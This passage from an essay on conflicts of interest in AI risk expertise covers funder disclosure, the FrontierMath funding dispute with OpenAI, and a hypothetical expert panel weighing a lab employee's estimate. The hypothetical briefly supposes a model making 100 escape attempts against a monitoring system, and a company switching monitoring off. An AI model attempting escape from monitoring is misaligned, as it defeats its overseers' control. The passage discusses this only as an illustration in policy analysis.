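Recording funders would also help with advocacy groups that depend on a few donors. A legislator who receives the same warning from five groups may think they reached it independently. If one foundation supports all five and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their warnings together provide less evidence than two independent warnings would. The foundation may only have chosen groups that already agreed with it, which would be a selection effect.

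Academics can hold several of these roles at once. Kahl describes the Alignment Project, a British government programme that had £27 million for research by February 2026. Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board, and his non-profit, LawZero, received a grant of up to £697,756. The government told the House of Lords that the board does not choose individual grants, but did not answer a question about which interests board members had declared. Kahl, who makes no allegation against Bengio, argues that each institution checks only its own decision, so perhaps nobody examines how an expert's roles affect one another.

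METR, an independent evaluator, tries to avoid having a financial interest in its findings. It has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has no fee to lose if a company dislikes the results. Companies have given it free access to models and computing credits, however, and the policy does not remove its dependence on them for access.

Epoch AI's late disclosure of who had funded FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, led to a dispute in January 2025. Epoch AI had announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after that report that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding, or that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions.

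Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organisation should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time o3 was announced. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders could not confirm that it had kept the agreement. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said the organisation could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

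Earlier disclosure of the funding would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part, but it would not have shown whether OpenAI's 25% score was right. To check that, Epoch AI was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested a different version with more computing power. Still, a policymaker could learn more from Epoch's test than from any statement about who had paid for the first one.

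### One estimate under four rules

A hypothetical government panel wants to estimate the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050. It averages experts' estimates in log-odds. Five academics have each said 5%, and three advocates have each said 20%. A lab employee who owns shares in the company then submits an estimate of 2%, based partly on an unpublished test in which a new monitoring system caught 97 of a model's 100 escape attempts.

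| Rule | Published result | What the panel keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 7.4%, with the employer named | The estimate and the evidence | Control over how readers adjust |
| Separate reporting | Lab 2%, academics 5%, advocates 20% | All the estimates and the disagreement between groups | A single figure to act on |
| Testimony without a vote | 8.6%, unless the evidence moves the others | Any evidence it can check | The employee's unexplained judgment |
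| Exclusion | 8.6% | Freedom from suspicion about the lab | The estimate and the test |

If the employee's conflict is disclosed, a reader who thinks labs play down danger might double the employee's odds. With nine experts, this would raise the average only from 7.4% to 7.9%. Another reader might dismiss the whole report because someone from a lab took part. Disclosing the conflict may also make the employee feel free to submit a lower figure, just as the advisers in the coin experiment gave higher figures after disclosing theirs.

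Separate reporting keeps the employee's figure from affecting anyone else's. But it also makes one person look like a group, so a newspaper might report that "the labs" put the risk at 2%. Still, a legislator would see that most of the disagreement about the odds is between the academics and the advocates.

If the employee testifies without voting, the panel can ask for the test logs. Suppose the logs confirm the test result, and all eight voting experts cut their odds by a quarter. The average falls to 6.6%, which is lower than if the panel had counted the employee's estimate and ignored the test. The panel might instead find in the logs that the company often switches the monitoring system off when staff use the model internally. If the experts then raise their odds by half, the average rises to 12.4%. In both cases the employee has more influence as a witness than as a voter, but only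 through evidence that the other experts have examined.

If the panel excludes the employee, it gets none of this and never learns that the monitoring was switched off. Exclusion is also hard to apply evenly. The advocates may depend on donors who expect warnings, and a panel that also removed them for that reason would publish an estimate of 5%. Leaving out the lab employee raises the panel's estimate by 1.2 percentage points, while leaving out the advocates too lowers it by 3.6.
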